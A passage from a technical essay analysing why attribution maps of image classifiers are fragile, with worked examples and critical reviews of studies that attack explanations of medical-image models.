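The weighted success rates probably understate what an attacker could achieve. The attack searched for texts that scored badly on the standard measures, and Burger applied the weighting only afterwards, to save more than a month of computing. An attacker who searched for low weighted similarity from the start might choose other words and succeed more often. The synonym scores also depend on the quality of word embeddings trained on Twitter posts. Such embeddings can place opposites close together because they occur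 in similar sentences, so work on clinical notes requires a distance measure that separates "hypertension" from "hypotension".

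## Why an attribution can move while the prediction stays

Suppose a classifier detects impaired kidney function from two blood markers, creatinine and cystatin C, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Both markers rise when the kidneys filter poorly, so they are largely redundant, and the classifier simply uses the larger one:

$$S(x_1, x_2) = 10 \max(x_1, x_2)$$

The prediction is positive if the score exceeds 4. A patient's values are 0.51 and 0.50 on one day and 0.50 and 0.51 on the next. The score is 5.1 both times, but the attributions change:

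| Method | At (0.51, 0.50) | At (0.50, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (5.1, 0) | (0, 5.1) |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | (2.60, 2.50) | (2.50, 2.60) |

A doctor who reads the gradient scores would think on Monday that only creatinine mattered, and on Tuesday that only cystatin C did.

### A jump in the slope

The gradient flips because the score depends only on the larger marker. The classifier has a kink where the markers are equal. As *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) notes, the maximum of two numbers is continuous everywhere but has no derivative where they are equal. ReLU networks have many such kinks, and a single ReLU can produce this one, since $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$.

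The jump stays the same size when the perturbation shrinks. If the markers differ by 0.001 instead of 0.01, swapping them still takes the gradient from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The ratio of map change to input change is 1,000 for the larger swap and 10,000 for the smaller one, and it grows without limit as the difference between the markers approaches zero.

Integrated gradients averages derivatives along a line, but it doesn't soften the jump here. Creatinine is the larger marker at every point between (0, 0) and (0.51, 0.50), so the gradient is (10, 0) the whole way. The result depends heavily on the baseline. From a baseline of (0, 0.1), the line to (0.51, 0.50) crosses the kink, and the perturbation moves the scores from (0.46, 3.64) to (0, 4.10), a much smaller change with no reversal.

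The zero baseline causes the same problem in any ReLU network without bias terms, the constants that a network adds to each unit's input. Without them, multiplying the network's input by a positive number multiplies every unit's input by the same number. The same units therefore stay active along the whole line from the baseline to the input, so the gradient is constant and averaging it has no effect. Most networks have bias terms, which may partly explain why Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients harder to attack than the other methods.

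Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) state in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that there may be no finite limit on how fast integrated gradients change with the input if the model contains ReLUs or maxima. For a smoother model, if the gradient changes at most $L$ times as fast as the input, no derivative exceeds $M$ in size, and feature $i$ has a range of $r_i$, then the attribution of feature $i$ changes at most $M + L r_i / 2$ times as fast as the input.

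SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which fall on both sides of the kink. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each marker, it would give (5.28, 4.72) before the perturbation and (4.72, 5.28) after. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) also found SmoothGrad more robust than the simple gradient and integrated gradients, in theory and in experiments.

### Why Shapley values move less

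Shapley values use the classifier's scores, not its slopes. With a fixed baseline of zero, creatinine alone gives a score of 5.1, cystatin C alone gives 5.0, and both together give 5.1. Creatinine therefore adds 5.1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, which averages to 2.60. Cystatin C adds 5.0 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 2.50. Because the score changes continuously with the inputs, these averages do too.

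The ranking still reverses, because creatinine led by only 0.10 and each attribution moved by 0.10. The cosine similarity between the two maps is 0.999, even though their rankings are opposite. When two features have nearly equal scores, even a very smooth attribution method can swap their ranks. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) therefore proposes a training method that widens the gaps between feature scores and ignores curvature.

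Redundant markers can cause more instability in the conditional version of the Shapley value, which fills in missing features only from patients who match the known features. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) derives upper limits on how far Shapley values can move when the input changes. For the conditional version, the limit can become infinite when features are perfectly correlated. The limits are finite if the software fills in missing features from a fixed baseline, or from other patients regardless of the known features. In a synthetic test with a logistic regression and 50 test cases, the largest changes occurred with the conditional version.

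### Second derivatives

For a classifier without kinks, calculus gives the change in the gradient exactly. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives $H_{ij} = \partial^2 S / \partial x_i \partial x_j$. Then

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) = \int_0^1 H(x + t\delta)\,\delta \, dt \approx H(x)\,\delta$$

Ghorbani and colleagues base their explanation of fragility on the approximation on the right. In a linear classifier the Hessian $H$ is zero, so gradients can be fragile only if the classifier is non-linear.

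The score obeys a different expansion:

$$S(x+\delta) \approx S(x) + \nabla S(x) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H(x)\, \delta$$

An attacker can choose $\delta$ at right angles to the gradient, which makes the middle term zero. Halving such a perturbation halves the change in the map but cuts the change in the score to a quarter. So a small perturbation can change the map noticeably while barely changing the score.

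An attacker also has many perturbations to choose from. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 independent directions, and holding one score constant to first order rules out only one of them. Holding all 1,000 ImageNet class scores constant would still leave at least 49,176. The gradient stays nearly constant along all of these only if $H\delta$ is close to zero for every one. In practice the attacker only needs to preserve the predicted class, which is easier than holding the scores constant. The kidney patient's score could fall by as much as 1.1 before the prediction changed.

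### The effect of dimension

To see why images might be especially fragile, Ghorbani and colleagues consider a classifier with one non-linear unit, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $g$ a smooth function. Its gradient is $g'(w \cdot x)\, w$ and its Hessian is $g''(w \cdot x)\, w w^\top$. Dividing the change in feature $i$'s derivative by the derivative itself gives

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)} \; w \cdot \delta$$

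As in an attack on a prediction, the attacker maximizes $w \cdot \delta$ by changing every feature by the full budget $\epsilon$. The maximum is $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights.

If all $d$ weights have the same size and their squares add up to one, each weight has size $1/\sqrt{d}$ and $\|w\|_1 = \sqrt{d}$. With inputs scaled to between 0 and 1 and a budget $\epsilon$ of 2/255 (two grey levels in an image), the factor $\epsilon \|w\|_1$ is about 1.76 for a 224 by 224 image and 0.035 for a table with 20 columns. A first-order approximation is not accurate for a factor as large as 1.76, so that value suggests a large effect but does not give its size.

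The growth with dimension comes from the way the budget works. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, prove a limit for the same one-unit model in terms of the perturbation's overall length:

$$\|\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x)\| \le \Big(\sup_z |g''(z)|\Big) \, \|w\|^2 \, \|\delta\|$$

The number of features, $d$, doesn't appear here, but it matters when an attacker may change every pixel by $\epsilon$, because the perturbation then has length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, which is again 1.76 for the image. A fixed limit on $\|\delta\|$ would remove this dependence on $d$.

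The calculation also depends on equal weights. If one pixel had all the weight, $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ would be 0.008 for an image of any size. Another assumption is that $g''/g'$ does not depend on the number of features. Ghorbani and colleagues justify this by treating the input as normalised. But an image of length one with 50,176 equal pixels would have pixel values of about 0.0045, which is smaller than the budget of 0.0078. With ordinary pixel values, $w \cdot x$ stays moderate only if the positive and negative contributions largely cancel.

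A more serious problem is that the formula gives the same relative change for every feature, so the one-unit model can make the whole map stronger or weaker but cannot move importance from one feature to another. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by the sum of its scores before comparing maps. For this model, the normalized simple-gradient map is $|w_i| / \|w\|_1$ at every input where the slope $g'$ is not zero, so it is perfectly stable by their similarity measures, even though they use the model to explain fragility.

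### Redirecting importance

Redirecting importance takes at least two units. For a classifier that adds up several of them with output weights $v_j$,

$$S(x) = \sum_j v_j \, g(w_j \cdot x), \qquad \nabla S(x) = \sum_j v_j \, g'(w_j \cdot x)\, w_j$$

The gradient is a sum of the feature patterns $w_j$, each weighted by $v_j\, g'(w_j \cdot x)$. On a radiograph, one pattern might cover the left lung and another the right. A perturbation that increases the slope $g'$ for one unit and decreases it for the other shifts the attribution map toward the first unit's lung, while the two units' effects on the score can cancel.

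The one-unit model cannot separate the map from the score either. As Ghorbani and colleagues note, the perturbation that changes its gradient most, $\epsilon$ times the sign of each weight, is also the perturbation that changes its score most. With several units the two perturbations generally differ. Ghorbani and colleagues work this out for patterns $w_j$ at right angles to one another. The change in the gradient is

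$$H\delta = \sum_j v_j \, g''(w_j \cdot x)\,(w_j \cdot \delta)\, w_j$$

For a perturbation of fixed length, this change is largest when $\delta$ points along the single pattern $w_k$ with the largest value of $|v_k\, g''(w_k \cdot x)|\,\|w_k\|^2$. The score changes fastest along the gradient, which combines all the patterns. If 100 units contributed equally to the gradient, the angle between the two directions would be about 84 degrees, and a step along $w_k$ would change the score at a tenth of the maximum rate.

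The kidney classifier has the same geometry if we smooth out its kink. Where the markers are equal, the score changes fastest when both rise together, and the gradient changes fastest at right angles to that, when one rises and the other falls. Small measurement errors can easily push one redundant marker up and the other down, which changes the gradient with little effect on the score.

Ghorbani and colleagues also measured the angle on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a network with smooth units and 73% accuracy. They concluded that the fragility of an explanation can be orthogonal to the fragility of the prediction. Making predictions more stable therefore may not stabilise the maps as much. Bhusal and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples often increased the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the class scores. This ratio can rise simply because the scores change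 less.

### Curvature of the output surface

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe fragility geometrically. All inputs with the same class score form a surface in the space of possible inputs, like a contour line on a map. The gradient at any input is perpendicular to this surface. Where the surface bends sharply, moving an input a short distance along it can greatly change the gradient's direction without changing the score.

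For the kidney classifier, the inputs with a score of 5.1 form two straight lines that meet in a corner at (0.51, 0.51). The patient's values move around that corner. The gradient points along the creatinine axis on one side and along the cystatin C axis on the other.

In a ReLU network the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. The gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the joins, where the curvature is infinite. To get finite values, Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLU with the softplus,

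$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

which rounds off the kink. The larger $\beta$ is, the sharper the bend and the closer the match to a ReLU.

Their theorem concerns the direction of the gradient, $n(x) = \nabla S(x) / \|\nabla S(x)\|$, so it captures exactly the redirection that the one-unit model lacks. (The surfaces of that model are flat, and $n$ doesn't turn at all.) For two nearby inputs $p$ and $p_0$ with the same score,

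$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}| \, d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C \, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $d(p, p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem requires the part of the surface near $p$ to be connected and the gradient there to have length at least $c$.

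The proof starts from the second derivative of the softplus, which never exceeds $\beta/4$. This and the sizes of the weights bound the Hessian. The curvature of the surface equals the second derivatives along it divided by the length of the gradient, so it is bounded when the Hessian is bounded and the gradient has a minimum length. Integrating the turning of $n$ along the shortest path gives the result.

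The minimum length $c$ matters in practice because the gradient is short where the score is nearly flat, and even a mild Hessian can then change its direction by a large angle.

Replacing the ReLU in the kidney classifier with a softplus shows how the limit behaves. The table compares the same two inputs as before. A change in direction of 1.41 corresponds to a right angle, and the largest possible change is 2.

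| $\beta$ | Score | Gradient at (0.51, 0.50) | Gradient at (0.50, 0.51) | Change in direction | Curvature limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.74 | (5.25, 4.75) | (4.75, 5.25) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 5.13 | (7.31, 2.69) | (2.69, 7.31) | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.10 | (10.0, 0.0) | (0.0, 10.0) | 1.41 | 13 |
| ReLU | 5.10 | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 1.41 | infinite |

The bound $|\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0)$ is nearly exact at $\beta = 10$ but too loose to be useful at $\beta = 1{,}000$. Smoothing at $\beta = 10$ also raises the score from 5.10 to 5.74, so the stable gradient belongs to a slightly different classifier.

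Dombrowski and colleagues also tested how far an attacker can push a real network. They took pairs of ImageNet photographs and perturbed one until its attribution map resembled the map of the other, so that a picture of a dog received the map of a cat. The attack minimised

$$\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\, \|p(x+\delta) - p(x)\|^2$$

where $\Phi_{\text{target}}$ is the map the attacker wants, $p$ is the network's full list of class probabilities, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search holds that list constant. On VGG-16, a convolutional network, they used 100 images for each of six attribution methods. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the list of probabilities was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results. The theorem covers only the gradient, but the attack also worked on integrated gradients and on methods that pass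 relevance backwards by special rules.

### How much carries over to large networks

The integral formula for the change in the gradient holds for a network of any size, provided its second derivatives are continuous. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use it to prove a simpler bound that doesn't require the score to stay constant. If the Hessian's norm never exceeds $H^*$, the gradient changes by at most $H^*$ times the length of any path between the two inputs.

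It is harder to turn this into a useful number for a particular network, because the proven upper limits on the Hessian norm multiply the norms of all the weight matrices. For a fully connected network with six weight matrices of norm 10 and $\beta = 10$, the formula in the 2020 paper allows a Hessian norm of up to about $3 \times 10^{12}$. Dombrowski and colleagues measured about 504 on a six-layer convolutional network with the same $\beta$. Ghorbani and colleagues derived a similar product of weight norms and called their calculation "suggestive rather than conclusive", since such limits are rarely tight. The evidence that damaging perturbations exist comes from the attacks, because a large upper limit doesn't prove that there is one.

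ReLU networks need separate treatment because their Hessian is zero everywhere except at the kinks, so $H\delta$ predicts no change in the gradient. The kidney classifier shows how wrong this prediction can be. The 2020 paper instead bounds the change by counting kinks. Along a path of constant output, the squared change in the gradient is at most the number of kinks crossed times the product of the squared weight norms. But the norm of a ReLU network's gradient is at most the product of the weight norms, so two gradients can never differ by more than twice that product. The kink count improves on this simpler bound only for paths that cross fewer than four kinks, which is very few for a deep network.

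The best support for the curvature account in larger networks comes from experiments in the 2020 paper. Dombrowski and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different values of $\beta$ and added random noise to the test images, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range. With no other stabilising measures, lowering $\beta$ from 10 to 1 reduced the Hessian norm from 504 to 59 and raised the average correlation between the original and noisy gradient maps from 0.34 to 0.61. Accuracy was 85.6% for both networks. The weight norms also stayed similar, which matters because larger weights can offset a lower $\beta$ and leave the network's function unchanged. However, the noise was random, and an attacker would search for the directions in which curvature is still high.

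The evidence on input dimension is weaker because Ghorbani and colleagues used different networks when comparing small CIFAR-10 images with larger ImageNet ones. A cleaner test would train the same kind of network on the same radiographs at several resolutions.

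## Attacks on explanations of medical images

Attribution maps of medical images are also fragile, and ordinary image processing can disturb them as much as a deliberate attack. The broadest test is in *Evaluating the robustness of explainable AI in medical image recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, *Machine Learning*, January 2026). It used three datasets of 224 by 224 pixel images from MedMNIST, a collection of standardised medical images: 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions in seven disease classes, 109,309 cross-sectional scans of the retina with four possible diagnoses, and 5,856 chest radiographs of children with or without pneumonia.

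The researchers fine-tuned eight networks, pretrained on ImageNet, on each dataset. Four were convolutional (ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG16 and ConvNeXt) and four were vision transformers (ViT, DeiT, PiT and MedViT, the last designed for medical images). Test accuracy was between 91% and 95% in every case.

They tested eight attribution methods on the convolutional networks: simple gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, and the Grad-CAM variants Grad-CAM++ and FinerCAM. Grad-CAM++ adds higher derivatives, and FinerCAM contrasts the predicted class with similar classes to bring out what distinguishes it. On the transformers, they tested two other methods, AttnLRP and LibraGrad combined with Grad-CAM++. AttnLRP passes relevance backwards through the network with special rules for attention layers. LibraGrad changes the backward pass so that gradient-based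 methods work better on transformers.

### The same attack on every method

Like the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, this attack is designed to lower the average score of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map. Each pixel can change by at most 2 grey levels out of 255, and a small penalty discourages a change of class. After at most 100 steps, the program returns the image with the lowest average score among those that kept the original class. Repetto and colleagues ran the attack on 100 randomly chosen test images for each method.

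The researchers compared the maps by SSIM, by Euclidean distance, and by their own spatial agreement score, which blurs both maps slightly before comparing where the importance lies. The table gives results for ResNet50 on the skin images. The last three columns show results for natural corruptions, which the researchers applied to the whole test set. A score of 1 means identical maps.

| Method | Agreement, attack | SSIM, attack | SSIM, reduced contrast | SSIM, JPEG compression | SSIM, speckle noise |
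|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Input times gradient | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| FinerCAM | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

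The researchers call SmoothGrad the most robust method for convolutional networks. Its SSIM under attack ranged from 0.62 to 0.93 across all four networks and three datasets, compared with 0.27 to 0.45 for the simple gradient. The SmoothGrad figure for ResNet50 on skin images is at the low end of its range.

The measures do not always agree. The simple gradient ranks second by spatial agreement but sixth by SSIM, and Repetto and colleagues conclude that its maps change pixel by pixel while their overall structure often survives. That may be right, but the agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated maps would get. Under the published formula, two independent maps of pure noise would score about 0.9 if half the pixels in each were zero and the rest followed an exponential distribution. Unrelated real maps would score lower because they concentrate importance more, but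 a score of 0.75 still does not mean that three-quarters of the importance stayed in place.

Dark backgrounds can also inflate SSIM. For ResNet50 under attack, SSIM with integrated gradients was 0.28 on skin images and 0.68 on retinal scans. With input times gradient it was 0.23 and 0.53, but with the simple gradient it was nearly the same on both, at 0.29 and 0.30. Retinal scans contain large black areas. Methods that multiply by the pixel value score those areas near zero both before and after the attack, so the two maps match there regardless of the attack. This probably accounts for much of the apparent stability on retinal scans.

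The distance measure depends on how much of the image a map covers. Under reduced contrast on ResNet50, Grad-CAM++ had an SSIM of 0.95 and a distance of 9.3, while SmoothGrad had an SSIM of 0.62 and a distance of 9.5. Grad-CAM++ highlights a broad region, which contains far more total importance than SmoothGrad's scattered dots, so even a small relative change in it produces a large distance. I would therefore give little weight to distance when comparing Grad-CAM with pixel-level methods.

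### Vision transformers

AttnLRP was more stable under attack than LibraGrad, the other transformer method, by every measure. Its SSIM ranged from 0.53 to 1.00 across the networks and datasets, compared with 0.27 to 0.59 for LibraGrad. MedViT, which was designed for medical images, had the lowest AttnLRP score of the four transformers on all three datasets.

Natural corruptions complicate the comparison. These are the results for ViT on the skin images:

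| Method and measure | Attack | Reduced contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, SSIM | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| LibraGrad, SSIM | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| AttnLRP, agreement | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| LibraGrad, agreement | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

AttnLRP scores better on SSIM in every column, but LibraGrad scores better on spatial agreement under all three corruptions. A hospital might choose LibraGrad based on these figures if it cares about which region is highlighted, or AttnLRP if it cares about fine detail.

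### Contrast, compression and speckle

Reduced contrast is the most informative of the three corruptions because it barely affects the predictions. On the skin images, the accuracy of the four convolutional networks fell by at most one percentage point, yet the SSIM of the simple gradient was only 0.36 to 0.57, depending on the network. Lighting or scanner settings can cause such a contrast difference without an attacker.

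The stability of explanations under reduced contrast depends on the network as well as the method. On the skin images, all three methods in the Grad-CAM family kept an SSIM of at least 0.84 on ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG16. On ConvNeXt, their SSIM fell to about 0.6, although accuracy was unchanged at 93%. Repetto and colleagues' statement that explanations change considerably under reduced contrast is therefore too sweeping for this family.

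Grad-CAM++ explanations changed little when contrast was reduced but much more under the attack, where their SSIM on ResNet50 was 0.53. One plausible reason is that such methods pool derivatives over a whole feature map. Unrelated changes in different places tend to cancel when pooled, but an attacker can push them all in the same direction.

The results for JPEG compression and speckle noise, a grainy pattern from the sensor or electronics, are harder to interpret. JPEG compression lowered ResNet50's accuracy on skin images from 91% to 77%, so the predicted class must have changed for at least 14% of the images. Speckle noise lowered its accuracy on chest radiographs from 94% to 64%. The researchers do not describe removing images whose predicted class changed, so the scores for these two corruptions include both fragile explanations and explanations that changed legitimately because the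 prediction did. Accuracy was stable under reduced contrast, but the predicted class could still have changed for a few images, or the model's confidence could have fallen for many.

On ConvNeXt, DeepLIFT's scores match those of input times gradient to two decimals under every corruption and on all three datasets. The software probably defaulted to ordinary gradients because DeepLIFT's special rules did not cover ConvNeXt's activation function, in which case both sets of scores come from the same method.

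### How strong was the attack?

On skin images, JPEG compression lowered the SSIM of ResNet50's simple gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT maps slightly more than the attack did, even though the attack was designed to change the maps as much as possible. Part of the reason may be that compression can change a pixel by more than 2 grey levels and often changed the class.

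Another possible reason is that the second derivatives of ReLU networks are zero almost everywhere, which hampers the search. Ghorbani and colleagues smoothed the ReLUs during their search, but Repetto and colleagues do not describe doing so. If they did not, the search for the simple gradient was guided by little more than the small penalty meant to keep the predicted class unchanged.

The results are consistent with this suspicion. ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG16 use ReLUs, while ConvNeXt uses a smooth activation function. On skin and chest images, the simple gradient's spatial agreement under attack was within 0.02 of its value under JPEG compression on all three ReLU networks. On ConvNeXt, it was 0.20 to 0.21 lower under attack than under compression. The retinal scans support the suspicion less clearly, because the attack also lowered agreement below the JPEG value on the ReLU networks,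 by 0.06 to 0.09, though the drop was still larger on ConvNeXt (0.17). A stronger attack might therefore produce lower scores on the ReLU networks than those published.

### SmoothGrad's nearly constant score

SmoothGrad's lead over the other methods also needs a closer look, because its scores barely changed from one disturbance to another. On ResNet50 with skin images, its SSIM was 0.62 under attack, 0.62 under reduced contrast, and 0.61 under both JPEG compression and speckle noise. The distance between maps stayed between 9.49 and 9.60. The attack is an optimised change of at most 2 grey levels that preserves the class, while the speckle noise is visible and cut accuracy to 73%. It would be strange for such different disturbances to have the same effect on the map.

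The most likely explanation is SmoothGrad's random sampling, which draws new noise on each run. If two runs on the same unaltered image already had an SSIM of about 0.62, a small disturbance would add little to the difference. This is an inference, because Repetto and colleagues report neither a comparison of repeat runs nor the number of noisy copies they averaged. It would be wrong if they used the same random noise for both maps.

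Other results only partly support the inference. For ConvNeXt on skin images, SmoothGrad's SSIM was again almost constant, at 0.81 or 0.82 in all four conditions. For VGG16 it ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, so the image change had some effect. As the attack's budget was raised step by step to 16 grey levels, SmoothGrad's maps also moved further from the originals, which sampling noise cannot explain.

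If the inference is right, the score of 0.62 is a poor measure of how far the attack moved the map. SmoothGrad could be more robust to the attack than its score suggests, but also less repeatable than a clinician would expect when software processes the same image twice. Running the method twice on each original image would show whether the inference is right and would take little computation. Averaging more copies would also help, because the random error in an average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of copies.

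### Moving importance to a chosen corner

An attacker may want a particular false map, not merely a different one. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) tried to move the importance on chest radiographs into a square in the top right corner, where it would make no diagnostic sense. The study extends their conference paper *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps* (2022).

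The researchers used 191,229 frontal radiographs from CheXpert, a public dataset. They trained and validated two convolutional networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, on all but 202 of these images to detect five findings: a collapsed area of lung (atelectasis), an enlarged heart, consolidation, oedema and fluid around the lung. The attack results come from the remaining 202 images. The researchers also trained a ResNet-50 on 7,022 brain MR images to classify tumours, and report similar conclusions.

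The seven attribution methods included guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a pixel-level map, and XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image. The attack searched for a small perturbation that pulled the map towards the target square while holding the prediction steady. It worked on all seven methods. The networks' AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher score than one without it) stayed at 0.88. Yet the new maps resembled the target more than they resembled the original maps. These are the DenseNet-121 results, averaged over the five findings:

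| Method | SSIM with original map | SSIM with target map |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Input times gradient | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| XRAI | 0.48 | 0.83 |

The target map is mostly blank, so some of its similarity to the new maps may come from empty background. The size of this effect is unclear because the tables omit the original maps' similarity to the target. In the published example images, however, the highlighted area shifts towards the chosen corner.

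SmoothGrad held up little better than the simple gradient under the targeted attack, with a similarity to the original map of 0.51 compared with 0.47. Random sampling noise would not gather importance in one corner. The two studies used different images and attack goals, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, the targeted attack is good evidence that SmoothGrad's lead in the MedMNIST tests does not make it safe against an attacker with access to the network.

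### A new prediction with the old map

Zhang and colleagues also tested the reverse attack, searching for a small perturbation for each finding that reversed the network's prediction while keeping the map as it was. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, although the radiograph looked the same and the highlighted regions stayed similar. Across the test set, the AUC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, so the networks almost always scored patients with a finding lower than patients without it. The SSIM between the original and new maps was 0.76 to 0.88.

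This is an explanation-preserving attack, which could falsely reassure a radiologist who uses the heat map as a check on the prediction.

However, an unchanged map is not always an error. For example, the simple gradient of a linear classifier correctly stays the same for patients with opposite diagnoses. A map for atelectasis could likewise highlight the lower lung because that region determines the prediction, whether positive or negative. An unchanged map is more troubling for methods meant to measure how much each pixel contributed to the score, since those contributions should change when the score drops sharply. Even then, a map rescaled for display can look the same although all its underlying values have shrunk.

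The researchers also tested the attack on a commercial vendor's research prototype, which produced its own heat maps. They had no access to its architecture or weights, so they generated the perturbations on three networks of their own. The prototype's average AUC on four findings fell by 8.6%, while the SSIM between its heat maps for the original and altered images was above 0.88 for each finding. The attack therefore transferred to the prototype, but its effect was much smaller than on the researchers' own networks. A drop of this size also suggests that many predictions changed little, and the heat maps for those images should be stable. The researchers report only this attack on the prototype's predictions, so we cannot conclude from the experiment whether an outsider could change its heat maps at will.

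### Prediction-saliency correlation

To put both failures on one scale, Zhang and colleagues introduced prediction-saliency correlation (PSC). For each test image $i$, let $p_i$ and $p_i'$ be the predictions before and after the perturbation, and $m_i$ and $m_i'$ the two maps. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, measures how far apart two distributions are, with zero for identical ones. PSC is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two divergences across the test images:

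$$\text{PSC} = \text{corr}_i\big(\text{JSD}(p_i, p_i'),\ \text{JSD}(m_i, m_i')\big)$$

PSC is based on the idea that a trustworthy map should change more when the prediction changes more. It runs from −1 to 1, and the researchers regard values above 0.5 as high. When the attack changed the predictions but held the maps steady, PSC was between 0.02 and 0.26. When it changed the maps but held the predictions steady, PSC was between 0.01 and 0.13. The confidence intervals are wide. For the highest values, the abstract gives intervals of 0.12 to 0.38 in the first test and 0.0 to 0.25 in the second.

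A low PSC partly reflects the design of these tests. The second attack deliberately keeps the prediction changes close to zero, and a correlation is hard to detect when one of its two quantities barely varies. Even a perfectly stable method could score near zero under that attack.

A high PSC can also be misleading, because correlation ignores scale. Suppose three images have prediction changes of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 and map changes of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. PSC is exactly 1, even though the maps changed greatly and the predictions barely changed. The separate AUC and SSIM values are therefore better evidence of both failures than PSC.

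### Whether radiologists can see the perturbation

An attack on a medical image is more dangerous if nobody can spot it. Zhang and colleagues showed two physicians 270 pairs of radiographs, each an original and a perturbed version in random order, and asked them to pick the perturbed one. Both physicians had first studied 150 labelled pairs. The one with 15 years of experience in thoracic imaging identified the perturbed image in 121 pairs (44.8%), and the one with two years did so in 63 (23.3%). The researchers conclude that the changes are hard for experts to see, and suggest that experience may help in detecting them.

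Guessing between the two images in each pair would give about 135 correct answers. The senior reader's 121 is compatible with guessing, so this reader probably could not see the difference. The junior reader got only 63, and guessing would produce a score that low far less than once in a billion tries. If the junior reader had to choose an image from every pair, they must have noticed some difference and usually misinterpreted it, since reversing every answer would have given 76.7% correct. The reader study is therefore weaker evidence of invisibility than its headline figure suggests, and it does not show that experience helps. In practice, though, a radiologist sees one image without the original beside it, which makes detection harder.

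### When the prediction changes too

An earlier study, *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Foote, Asif and colleagues, 2021), tested attacks on a network's predictions, not on explanations of them. The network, a ResNet-18 that detects tumour cells in small patches of breast tissue, had a mean accuracy of 89% and an AUC of 0.96 on 2,035 patches. Perturbations tailored to each image reversed its answer every time, even when limited to half a grey level per pixel, the smallest change that can alter a stored pixel value. A single pattern, added to patches the network had not seen, reversed 319 of 376 correct tumour detections (84.8%).

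The highlighted areas in the attribution maps also moved, away from the tumour cells when the network stopped detecting a tumour and towards healthy cells when it wrongly detected one. Foote and colleagues judged this by eye. Because the predicted class had changed too, these results are not evidence of fragility.

The tissue-image results help to interpret the chest radiograph experiments. The attack on tissue images did not constrain the heat maps, and they changed with the prediction. In the radiograph experiments, the maps stayed the same because the search required it. Heat maps may therefore track an ordinary change of prediction reasonably well and still fail against an attacker who takes them into account.

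The pathologist in this study had to decide whether tumour cells were present, a more realistic task than the radiologists had. Across two rounds with 20 tumour patches, the pathologist recognised tumour in 17 and then 18 of the originals, and in 18 of the perturbed versions both times. The perturbation that fooled the network made no apparent difference to the diagnosis, but the test was small, with 20 patches and one reader.

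### Newer and larger models

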